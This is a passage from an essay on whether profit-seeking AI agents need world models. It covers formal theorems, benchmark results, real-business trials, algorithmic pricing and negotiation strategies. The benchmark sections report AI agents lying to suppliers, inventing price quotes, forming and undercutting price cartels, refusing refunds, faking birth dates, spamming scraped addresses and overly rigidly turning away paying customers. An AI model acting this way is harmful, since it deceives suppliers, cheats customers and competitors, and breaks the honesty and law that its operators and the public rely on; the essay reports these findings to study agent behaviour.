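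The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's model includes rare events, which is an important gap. If an event happens 1% of the time, the error bound for δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101 is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Its model could omit events such as strikes and new laws.

The theorem assumes that the agent meets a performance guarantee on every goal the observer uses, and no real agent is that reliable. But in an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later proved a version of the theorem that requires only low average regret.

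The theorem doesn't apply directly to an agent with a single narrow objective, because an observer can't give it either-or goals. It also doesn't apply to purely short-sighted agents, which need not reveal a world model. But a general-purpose model running a vending business accepts instructions in plain language, and its developers trained it to follow many of them. To the extent that it reliably follows long and varied instructions, the theorem is evidence that it contains a world model of the environments in which it does so. The vending objective adds nothing to this evidence, which comes from everything else the system can do.

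*General agents contain world models* also compares the two DeepMind theorems and finds that adapting to new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how each state leads to the next. If two things change together, the agent needs to know which causes the other only when something interferes with one of them. An agent with one objective in a changing world may therefore need deeper causal knowledge than an agent with many objectives in a stable one.

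### Random choices, hidden facts and fewer goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the theorem about many goals in three ways, first to agents that choose partly at random. Such an agent can hide some of its ignorance by randomizing its answers. With a failure rate of one half, it could flip a coin on every either-or goal and reveal nothing. With a lower failure rate, it still has to favour the likelier alternative when the difference is large. The error bound is looser than for an agent that never randomizes. With *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the bound is about 0.08 instead of 0.05.

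Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals the agent must be able to achieve. The original proof uses goals that combine a huge number of alternative sequences, while the new one uses goals that combine only two, such as "the door opens on all of the next three pushes, or it stays shut on all of the next five". The error also shrinks faster in the new proof as the goals get longer.

The third extension, to agents that can't see the full state of their environment, is less impressive than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true, hidden states, so an agent may achieve one without knowing it. In the proof, only an optimal agent's first move, which commits it to one alternative, requires any knowledge, and it can act at random afterward. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the agent wouldn't need to know the hidden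 probabilities.

That caveat matters for profit, because a company can observe its bank balance but not a supplier's intentions. Nayebi's treatment of hidden facts fits this situation better. In Nayebi's tests, an agent bets on what it will observe after taking a given series of actions. If one result in each bet is at least 75% likely and the agent's average regret is 5%, it can back the less likely result at most 7.5% of the time. It must also remember enough to distinguish situations that look identical now but call for opposite bets. For example, an agent that has to predict late deliveries must distinguish between two suppliers that both delivered on time today if only one has a history of missed orders.

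Bets at even odds reveal only which result the agent expects. Nayebi proves that bets at many different odds reveal the probabilities, much as varying the chance of a cancelled vote did in the importer example. In both cases, the agent needs precise knowledge only because the tests are varied enough to reward precision.

### Models that get only the scores right

An importer who faces the same uncertain election every year can manage knowing only that electric scooters earn $62.50 on average and petrol ones $37.50. Those two numbers are a value-equivalent model that doesn't represent the mayor, the council or the ban. They fail only when conditions change. For example, if the incumbent is certain to win, an importer who relies on them will still order electric scooters and will earn $30 on average instead of $70.

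*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Christopher Grimm, André Barreto, Satinder Singh and David Silver, 2020) sets out the general idea. It defines value equivalence relative to a set of policies and a set of value functions, which estimate how much future reward to expect from each state. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if both give the same result for the next reward plus the expected value of the next state, for every policy and value function in those sets. Many wrong models meet this condition when the sets are small, but fewer do as the sets grow, and only the true model does once they are rich enough.

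DeepMind's MuZero, first described in 2019, planned with a model like this. Unlike AlphaZero, it had to learn its model. The developers trained the model to predict the reward, the eventual result and the moves a strong player would choose, but not what the board or screen would look like. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. Its model may have contained more information than it needed to achieve those scores, but its training didn't require this.

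*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that, for a single choice, an agent that uses a world model can't do better than the best rule for deciding directly from the same information. The model calculates its predictions from that information, so they contain no new evidence. The theorem doesn't account for the size of the systems, however, and a good rule might still be harder to learn or store than a world model.

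Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much information about the world an agent's behaviour must contain to maximise a single objective. Their agent sees the full state and always takes the same action in the same state. With *n* states and *m* actions, it has *m*ⁿ possible policies. If every environment is equally likely at the outset, every policy is equally likely to be the best one, because swapping the labels on two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is. Learning which policy is best therefore provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment.

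In an environment with 20 states and five actions, the best policy for one objective provides about 46 bits of information about the environment. A full description of that environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each. This is true of any objective under which some states are worth more than others. A policy can therefore be perfect for one objective and leave almost everything about the environment undetermined.

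These results support the same conclusion as the theorems that require accurate models. Nayebi summarizes it as "Necessity is task-relative", meaning that an agent needs broad knowledge when its goals or conditions vary, but not to be skilled at one goal in fixed conditions.

### Can one open-ended goal stand in for many?

One could try to apply the theorem about many goals to the single goal of maximizing profit. A company with that goal has to rent premises, hire staff, win contracts and settle disputes, each of which takes several steps. If one open-ended objective requires enough varied subgoals, an agent that pursues it well might have to be competent at all of them, and so contain a model of everything they involve.

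This is an inference that nobody has proved, and the calculation by Harwood and colleagues counts against its simplest form. Their result holds whether the agent collects rewards for a fixed period or maximizes its average reward forever. In both cases, the best policy provides only 46 bits of information in the 20-state example. So an objective with no end point doesn't force an agent to have a complete model if its environment is fixed and fully visible.

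An agent can also be good at making a profit without being good at every subgoal. A company that is bad at hiring can use contractors, and one that is bad at lawsuits can settle them. Pursuing profit leads only to subgoals that increase profit, whereas the proof relies on goals that test every response of the environment, whether or not anything useful depends on it. For example, a business doesn't need to know whether a door sticks on 30% or 35% of pushes unless the difference affects a decision.

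For the argument to work, the agent would need some part that accepts subgoals as instructions and can achieve many that it has never practised. Those subgoals would have to depend on all the facts the model is supposed to cover. Failure at any of them would have to reduce profit enough that low regret on profit guaranteed low regret on the subgoal. A research team could test this by training an agent on profit alone, finding the part that carries out its subgoals, and giving it the either-or goals from the proof.

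Uncertainty about the future makes the argument more plausible. A company may hear in March that a supplier is short of cash, and not know until June whether it will need that fact to negotiate a price, cancel an order or offer a loan. This resembles Wentworth's condition that later information determines which problem the agent must solve. But an uncertain future mostly means that conditions may change, and the theorem by Richens and Everitt covers changing conditions without appealing to subgoals.

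The size of the real world is a more practical reason to expect a model. A business described by just 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion possible states. No agent could learn the best action for each one separately, so it has to generalize from the few it has seen. A compact model of causes and effects is one way to do that, and probably a good one when the business is complicated. But simple rules also generalize, and none of the theorems establishes whether they are harder to learn than a model.

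### What counts as the environment

In all of these theorems, the "environment" is a list of states or variables that a mathematician has written down, and the "world model" is a model of that list. The environment in the DeepMind experiment had 20 states. A robot that meets the conditions of the many-goals theorem in a warehouse must encode how the doors and shelves respond to it, but it needn't encode anything about the company that owns the warehouse.

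The theorem by Richens and Everitt requires knowledge of more of the world, because its list of variables must include every shared cause of the variables already on it. Tracing the causes of a company's profit soon leads to customers, courts and elections. But the theorem doesn't determine how finely to divide these into variables. The importer's causal model treats the council as a single variable with two probabilities, one for each mayor. It doesn't include individual councillors or why they might vote for a ban. A more detailed diagram of the same city would require the importer to know much more only if the importer also had to cope with changes to the details, such as one councillor resigning.

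The theorem's shifts also don't include the appearance of factors that weren't on the list. An importer could be robust to every change in the election and the vote and still not know what to do when a rival starts renting out scooters by the minute.

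## Does maximizing profit require modelling customers, rivals and regulators?

Nobody has proved how much knowledge of people a profit-seeking agent needs, but since 2025 several companies have published results from having language models run businesses. Economists have also tested pricing programs with almost no knowledge, and some have done surprisingly well.

### A simulated year of vending

Vending-Bench 2 scores an agent only on its bank balance after a simulated year of running a vending machine. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay its daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs reports that a full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

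Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models to the results in late September, and GPT-6 Astra still led. The table shows their balances when playing alone and the conduct that Andon Labs observed, some of it in a competitive version of the test.

| Model | Average balance, playing alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
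| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier quotes, joined price cartels, paid almost no refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented supplier quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds |

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year. Even Astra's balance is only about a quarter of that. If the estimate is anywhere near right, the results come from agents that optimize only moderately well, so they can't show what an agent would need to know to earn $50,000.

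The skills involved are easier to see in a weaker model's failures than in the steady work and good prices of the best models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8 with its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which earned far more. Opus 4.8 wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It also often left its vending machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

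Paying fraudsters and bargaining badly look like failures to predict people, while leaving the machine empty is poor stock management. Another of Opus 4.8's mistakes may have come from knowing too much about business in general. In the competitive version, where customers almost always buy the cheapest option, it priced its Coke well above its rivals' and wouldn't lower the price when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". That works for some real brands, but in this market a seller that had no theory of customers and simply cut its price whenever sales stopped would have done better.

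Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", though it still trailed Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that at "Max" the model wrote so much that it had to compress its memory more than twice as often, and so lost more information. The model had the same knowledge of the world at both settings, so a large part of its score depended on something other than that knowledge.

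The two models' training also differed. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on material covering business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, but left that material out for Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty. In its own tests, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 markedly more honest as an agent, but somewhat less robust in several agentic settings. Opus 4.8 could presumably have explained how an advance-payment scam works, but it still paid the scammers. Broad knowledge doesn't help if a system fails to apply it at the right moment, and practice with hostile counterparts may teach that skill better than more reading would. Anthropic changed other things between the two models, though, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of this training.

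### Cartels, fake quotes and unpaid refunds

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each agent only on its own balance. In a round on July 24, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

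In one episode from these games, which Reece (2026) quotes from TechCrunch, every agent was buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

An invented example shows why a seller might be tempted to break a price agreement. If 90 customers a day split evenly among three vending machines charging the agreed $2.15, and each sale makes $0.65 in profit, each seller earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. If one seller drops its price to $2.14 and all the customers switch to its machine, it earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 a day until the other two notice. An agent that wants to profit this way has to predict that customers will switch for a cent and that rivals will keep to the agreed price for at least a day or so. It also has to consider what rivals will do afterwards, because they may not agree to anything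 again.

Inventing a quote takes a different kind of prediction, because the lie works only if the supplier believes it and can't check it. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it can see at that moment) or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the fake price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

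Refusing refunds requires the agent to predict what customers and managers can do in response. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one of those runs, Opus 5 had reasoned that ignoring the emails carried no clear penalty.

The table below lists the predictions behind the main tactics and simpler ways an agent might arrive at the same behaviour.

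| Tactic | What the agent has to predict | A substitute for predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a lower quote | That the supplier will believe it, and would rather cut its price than lose the order | Naming a figure 20% below the last price in every negotiation |
| Agreeing on a price floor and undercutting it | How customers will react, and how long rivals will hold to the deal | Trying a one-cent cut and watching sales |
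| Ignoring refund requests | That nobody will impose a cost | Stopping refunds and watching for a penalty |
| Avoiding dishonest suppliers | Which offers are too good, or too odd, to be true | Never paying a new supplier in advance |
| Making a rival dependent on one's supplies | What the rival needs and where else it could buy | None that is simple |

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the most elaborate example, in which Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's supplies and dictate its prices. Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and in a separate set of simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. But it finished last in the arena, behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

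GPT-5.5 earned well with less misconduct. It made more money than Opus 4.7 in the arena, although it made less when each played alone. It quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer who asked, while Opus 4.7 paid none of the hundreds of refund requests it received. GPT-5.5 joined price cartels in some games, but it accepted no invitations in the five games against Fable 5. Later, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games.

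Modelling other people makes more tactics available, but the AI models that used those tactics most didn't reliably earn the most. Honest play doesn't show that an AI model understands people poorly, because an honest negotiator still benefits from guessing the lowest price a supplier will accept. GPT-6 Astra may have been very good at this.

The simulation provides little evidence about whether companies need to model regulators. Agents could report each other to management, but every report received the same automated reply, saying that it might or might not be acted upon, and nothing followed. Opus 5 recognized at one point that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar agreements anyway. An agent that assumed the authorities would do nothing would have been right. A real company that assumed this might not discover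 its mistake until an investigation began years later. Because feedback can be this slow, it is useful to know the law in advance.

### Fifteen real businesses

Agents in Vending-Bench sell a product that people already want, in a place where customers walk past it. Andon Labs released a harder test, Make Me a Million-Bench, on December 5, 2026. Three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 per business, and had to decide what to sell. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The rules prohibited unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

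All 15 businesses lost money. The losses of individual businesses come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Average loss | Sales | Revenue | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | $0 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | $698 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | $128 | $130 and $311 |

An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten every one of them. Astra came close to doing that, spending only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". But 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. The ranking is therefore hard to interpret, because an agent that correctly foresaw how few strangers buy from a three-day-old shop would earn the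 same score as one that was merely reluctant to act. Astra also lost sales by misjudging people. According to Faisal, it refused people who were ready to pay because it applied the 24-hour delivery limit too strictly.

Claude did find buyers. Its two best sellers were energy-code reports that builders need for permits, which brought in $316, and funeral programmes printed the same day, which brought in $338. The funeral business still lost $503, so it must have spent about $840, presumably most of it on advertising. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

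That difference nearly accounts for the losses. Claude's 11 sales averaged about $63. At a 4% rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and about $940 more in revenue. Its five businesses together lost $1,013, so they would have come within $100 of breaking even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. Better knowledge of what makes people buy might have closed the gap in rates, and so might time, because a new shop lacks the reviews and returning customers of an established one.

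In Vending-Bench, an agent never has to make customers notice a product or trust a website. A high score shows that a model can deal with suppliers and keep its shelves full, but it is weak evidence that the model can find something people want. The real businesses made all 12 of their sales through Google Ads, so the agents were paying for Google's ability to predict who would click, which is one way a company can buy part of a model of human behaviour.

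The models also had trouble with real institutions' requirements. Gemini twice made up a date of birth for sign-up forms, while Claude refused to give a false one. Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help.

The trial lasted three days, less than 1% of Vending-Bench's simulated year, and took place in the weeks before Christmas with only five businesses per model. Many shops started by people would also be losing money by then. The 15 businesses made only 12 sales in total, which gave the agents very little to learn from, so the trial mostly tested the knowledge the models started with. It was too short to show whether they could have learned the rest of what they needed.

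An earlier trial with real money, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), went worse. It gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as it could. After 72 hours they had earned nothing from customers, and their only revenue was $5 that one model paid itself. They had spent about $360 on transactions, and the researchers had spent about $2,800 on running them. Several models were inactive for most of the trial, one of them for more than 40 hours straight.

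Two of the other models drew complaints by ignoring how people would react. Grok 4.5 gathered about 780 email addresses of job seekers from a public forum and advertised a résumé service to them so persistently that one of them started a thread to complain. Qwen 3.8, which was selling software reviews, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, because the payment company would email these on its behalf. In its reasoning, Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that it was legitimate. It understood people at least well enough to consider the right question, but this didn't change what it did. The researchers stopped the run when recipients complained.

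Longer trials have also taken place on a small scale. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real vending machines, run by six models, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in total sales. It doesn't say that they made a profit.

### Pricing programs that know only recent prices

The best evidence that a program can profit without a broad world model comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020). In its experiment, simple learning programs, not language models, set prices against each other in a simulated market. They reached prices well above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

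The main version has two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Each round, each seller picks one of 15 prices, and a formula uses those prices to determine how many customers buy from each seller and how many buy nothing. If each seller picked its most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47. If they acted as a monopoly, both would charge about 1.92.

Each program sees only the two prices from the previous round. Since there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs, and 15 prices to choose from after each pair, everything the program knows fits in a table of 3,375 numbers. Each number estimates the present and future profit from charging a price *p* after a pair of prices *s*. After every round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

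*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* [ *π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′) ]

Here *π* is the profit just earned and *s*′ is the new pair of prices. The maximum is the highest entry for that pair, *δ* is the weight given to the future (0.95 in the main version), and *α* sets how fast new experience replaces old. At first the program often picks prices at random, but over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest entry. This method is called Q-learning.

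In a representative case, the programs ended up earning about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition. Each seller made a profit of roughly 0.32 per round in the experiment's units, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly. The 85% fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back to their earlier levels. Human cartels punish cheating in much the same way, but nothing in the table represents a rival, an agreement or a threat. The table estimates the profit from each price without predicting anything else about the market, so it is close to a value-equivalent model.

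How much this proves depends partly on whether the programs really learned to punish. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) argue that high prices in experiments like this come more from imperfect exploration than from sophistication. In their account, the programs stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. If so, the result would be less alarming to competition authorities, but it would be stronger evidence that high profits don't require understanding, at least when the rival is equally limited.

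The way pricing programs learn also affects the prices they reach. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024), John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what they would have earned at other prices. When the programs gave no weight to the future, the better-informed ones ended up at competitive prices, while the others could end up close to the monopoly price. The extra information about demand reduced the sellers' profits because it showed that undercutting was worthwhile. Better information can't lower a seller's expected profit if the seller uses it well and its rival's behaviour stays the same, but both sellers can earn less when both become better informed.

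The programs needed a lot of practice, which is a more serious limitation for the question of world models. In the representative case, they took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years. A company could train the program in a simulator first, but somebody would have to know enough about customers and rivals to build it. The market also never changed in the main version, and each program only had to set one price. Its table of 3,375 entries contained no information about how to respond to a competition authority.

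Some evidence comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations and inferred from changes in pricing patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This fits the experiments, but outsiders can't see what information the software had or whether it learned in the same way.

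Language models reach similar prices far faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in a market based on the one Calvano and colleagues used. They gave each agent a record of recent rounds and its own notes, and told it to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Within 300 rounds, pairs of agents were charging well above the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. An analysis of the agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid price wars.

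GPT-4 needed 300 rounds where the Q-learning program needed 850,000, which illustrates the value of broad knowledge. GPT-4 had read about price wars before it entered the market, while the Q-learning program had to discover them by trial and error. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4 had already learned an enormous amount, and its training text may have included economics papers on this type of market. Still, in a market this simple, a broad world model seems to substitute for practice, and an agent with enough practice can do without one.

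Agents that can communicate have options beyond setting prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that language-model sellers were more likely to collude when they could message each other, and that this tendency varied between models. In the 2026 arena games, agents that could write emails proposed price floors, divided up products and threatened price wars. A Q-learning program could in principle learn which of a few fixed messages to send, but it would need to practise against a great many rivals.

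### An experiment that could isolate the effect of knowledge

All the agents that ran businesses were general-purpose models, so they already knew a great deal about people and institutions when they started. They used that knowledge, but we can't tell whether they needed it, because nobody ran the same business with an agent that lacked it. Improvements over time don't show whether the knowledge was necessary either. Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a real shop for Anthropic, lost money in its first phase and did better in its second. But the second phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026).

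A better experiment would start by rewriting the vending task so that a system without language could attempt it. Every action, including every message to a supplier or rival, would be a choice from a fixed menu, such as "ask for 10% less" or "propose a price floor". Five kinds of agent could then run the same business:

- a general-purpose model
- the same model after researchers have removed as much as they can of its knowledge of people and commerce
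- the same model after they have removed a similar amount of unrelated knowledge, to check whether removal does damage in itself
- a small learning program trained only in the simulator
- a set of fixed rules written by a person

Each agent would first run the business in stable conditions. The researchers would then change the conditions without warning or retraining the agents. A trusted supplier might start cheating, a new rival might respond to prices in an unfamiliar way, or the authorities might start fining agents that fix prices.

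If the small program matched the general-purpose model throughout, this would refute the claim that the objective requires a broad world model, at least for this menu of actions and this standard of performance. If it kept up only until conditions changed, the result would support Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with change. If removing the general-purpose model's knowledge of people lost it a lot of money, but removing its knowledge of chemistry lost it little, this would show that its knowledge of people was useful. The researchers would also have to vary how much practice the small program got, since the pricing experiments suggest that practice and knowledge can substitute for each other.

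Distinguishing two agents whose true averages differ by $1,000 would take around 46 runs of each. At GPT-6 Astra's price of about $810 in fees per run, that would cost about $37,000 per agent for each set of conditions. The estimate is based on Astra's leaderboard average over five runs, $15,515 plus or minus $1,074, and assumes that the margin is a standard error and that other agents' results vary about as much.

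## Does winning a negotiation require a model of the other side?

Vending-Bench can't isolate how much it helps to understand a counterpart, because haggling with wholesalers is only one part of running a vending business. Contests that score agents on negotiation alone come closer. A deal needs the other side's consent, so it helps to estimate that side's limit (the worst deal it would accept) and the alternatives that determine it, such as an offer from another buyer. It also helps to know the other side's priorities and how it is likely to react, since a low bid may lead to a counteroffer or end the talks.

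Suppose a shop and a shelving manufacturer have agreed on a price but still have to settle the delivery date and when the shop will pay.

| Term | Worth to the shop | Worth to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery in 1 week | $600 | $0 |
| Delivery in 2 weeks | $300 | $100 |
| Delivery in 3 weeks | $0 | $200 |
| Payment on delivery | $0 | $600 |
| Payment after 30 days | $100 | $300 |
| Payment after 60 days | $200 | $0 |

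If the shop and the manufacturer don't know each other's priorities, they might compromise on both issues and agree to delivery in two weeks with payment after 30 days, which is worth $400 to each. But the shop cares mostly about speed and the manufacturer mostly about cash. A shop that knew this would offer to pay on delivery in return for getting the shelves in a week. That deal is worth $600 to each, 50% more than the compromise.

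Knowing the other side's limit mostly affects how the two sides divide the gains. If the manufacturer knew that the shop had no other supplier and would accept any deal worth at least $300, it could insist on payment on delivery and take two weeks to deliver. It would then get $700 and leave the shop with $300.

The shop might find the better deal without estimating anything. It could ask the manufacturer what matters most, though the manufacturer might exaggerate. It could also propose the possible deals one at a time and see which one the manufacturer accepts.

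### A strategy that only counts offers

Researchers have entered negotiating programs in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) every year since 2010. Nearly all the strong entries use machine learning or try to work out the opponent's preferences from its offers. In *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022), Dave de Jonge introduced MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), a strategy that does neither. In de Jonge's experiments, it consistently beat top agents from several years of the contest.

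Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, describe how it works:

1. Before the talks begin, the agent lists every possible agreement from best to worst for itself.
2. On each turn, it compares how many different offers it has made with how many it has received. If it hasn't made more than its opponent, it proposes the next offer on its list.
3. If it has made more, it repeats one of its old offers at random and so waits for the opponent to concede something.
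4. It accepts any offer at least as good for it as the worst one it is currently willing to propose.
5. It never proposes or accepts a deal that is worse for it than no deal.

If the shop and the manufacturer both use MiCRO, the shop opens by asking for delivery in one week and payment after 60 days. The manufacturer replies with delivery in three weeks and payment on delivery. The shop then moves to payment after 30 days, and the manufacturer to delivery in two weeks. On its third turn the shop proposes delivery in one week with payment on delivery. This is the next offer on the manufacturer's list, so the manufacturer accepts, and each side gets $600. Each side gave up the term it valued less, which was the one the other valued more, and neither agent estimated anything about the other.

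Ties aside, two MiCRO agents never settle on a deal if another deal would have been better for both. The better deal would have been higher on both agents' lists, so they would have agreed to it sooner.

ANAC's traditional problems suit this strategy. They offer a fixed list of issues, each with a few options, and an agent's score for an offer ω is a weighted sum:

*u*(ω) = *w*₁*e*₁(ω₁) + *w*₂*e*₂(ω₂) + … + *w*ₘ*e*ₘ(ωₘ)

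Here *e*ⱼ is how much the agent likes the option chosen for issue *j*, and *w*ⱼ is how much that issue matters to it. The scores are private and never change during the talks. With several issues, the possible scores tend to be many and closely spaced, so each step down the list lowers either side's score only slightly. The number of new offers each side makes is therefore a reasonable measure of how much it has conceded. It would be a bad measure if, for example, the shop lost $500 with its first concession and the manufacturer lost $5.

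The agents also need enough time to work through their lists. Suppose the only issue is a price from $1,000 to $1,500, in steps of a dollar. Two MiCRO agents starting at opposite ends would need about 250 offers each to meet in the middle. With only six offers each, they would not reach a deal, but a buyer with a rough idea of the seller's limit could start near it.

MiCRO's results were more mixed in the contest than in the experiments. It finished ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. A later analysis of the 2022 entries found that it formed the best "empirical Nash equilibrium", meaning that if everyone used it, nobody could gain by switching to another submitted strategy. So it was a good choice against opponents who had also chosen well, although several entries did better against that year's mix of opponents.

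Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to negotiations among three or more agents, and the extended version beat the winners of ANAC's 2015, 2017 and 2018 contests. Its agents concede only if every other agent has conceded at least as much. If they instead matched whichever opponent had conceded most, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a third agent gave up nothing and got an excellent deal.

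MiCRO is a counterexample to the claim that negotiating well always requires a model of the other side. De Jonge concluded more narrowly that the contest's traditional problems may be too simple for sophisticated opponent models to help, and presented MiCRO as a benchmark, not as a strategy for practical use.

### Freight prices when partners are scarce

De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, placed simple negotiations in a harder market. Nine programs negotiated freight prices, both as shippers and as carriers. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at once, with six turns each. A matching procedure then gave each shipper at most one carrier, favouring cheaper carriers for shippers and higher-paying shippers for carriers. A carrier could therefore agree on a good price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

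The researchers ran 400 rounds with all nine programs on both sides. They then made one side scarce by removing two programs from it. They rotated through all 36 possible pairs of removed programs and ran 432 rounds with each side scarce. The table shows how the programs did as carriers. The margin is the price minus the route's true average price, or zero when a carrier gets no job.

| Program | What it estimates about the other side | Margin, balanced | Margin, shippers scarce | Jobs won, balanced | Jobs won, shippers scarce |
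|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | Nothing explicit; imitates OPT2's offers | $98.50 | $65.10 | 79% | 62% |
| RL | Nothing explicit; learned by trial and reward | $90.40 | $40.80 | 62% | 16% |
| OPT2 | What it will accept, from the trend in its offers | $83.50 | $64.40 | 80% | 69% |
| OPT | What it will accept, from its last offer | $79.80 | $75.40 | 79% | 76% |
| IS | Its limit, using 24 guesses | $71.40 | $30.60 | 69% | 23% |
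| ML | Nothing explicit; imitates OPT2's offers | $46.40 | $59.90 | 89% | 86% |
| RL2 | Nothing explicit; learned against rivals | $28.70 | $36.40 | 92% | 92% |
| RV | Nothing; fixed rules that consider its other talks | −$21.80 | −$40.40 | 92% | 89% |
| R | Nothing; fixed rules | −$45.80 | −$62.10 | 93% | 94% |

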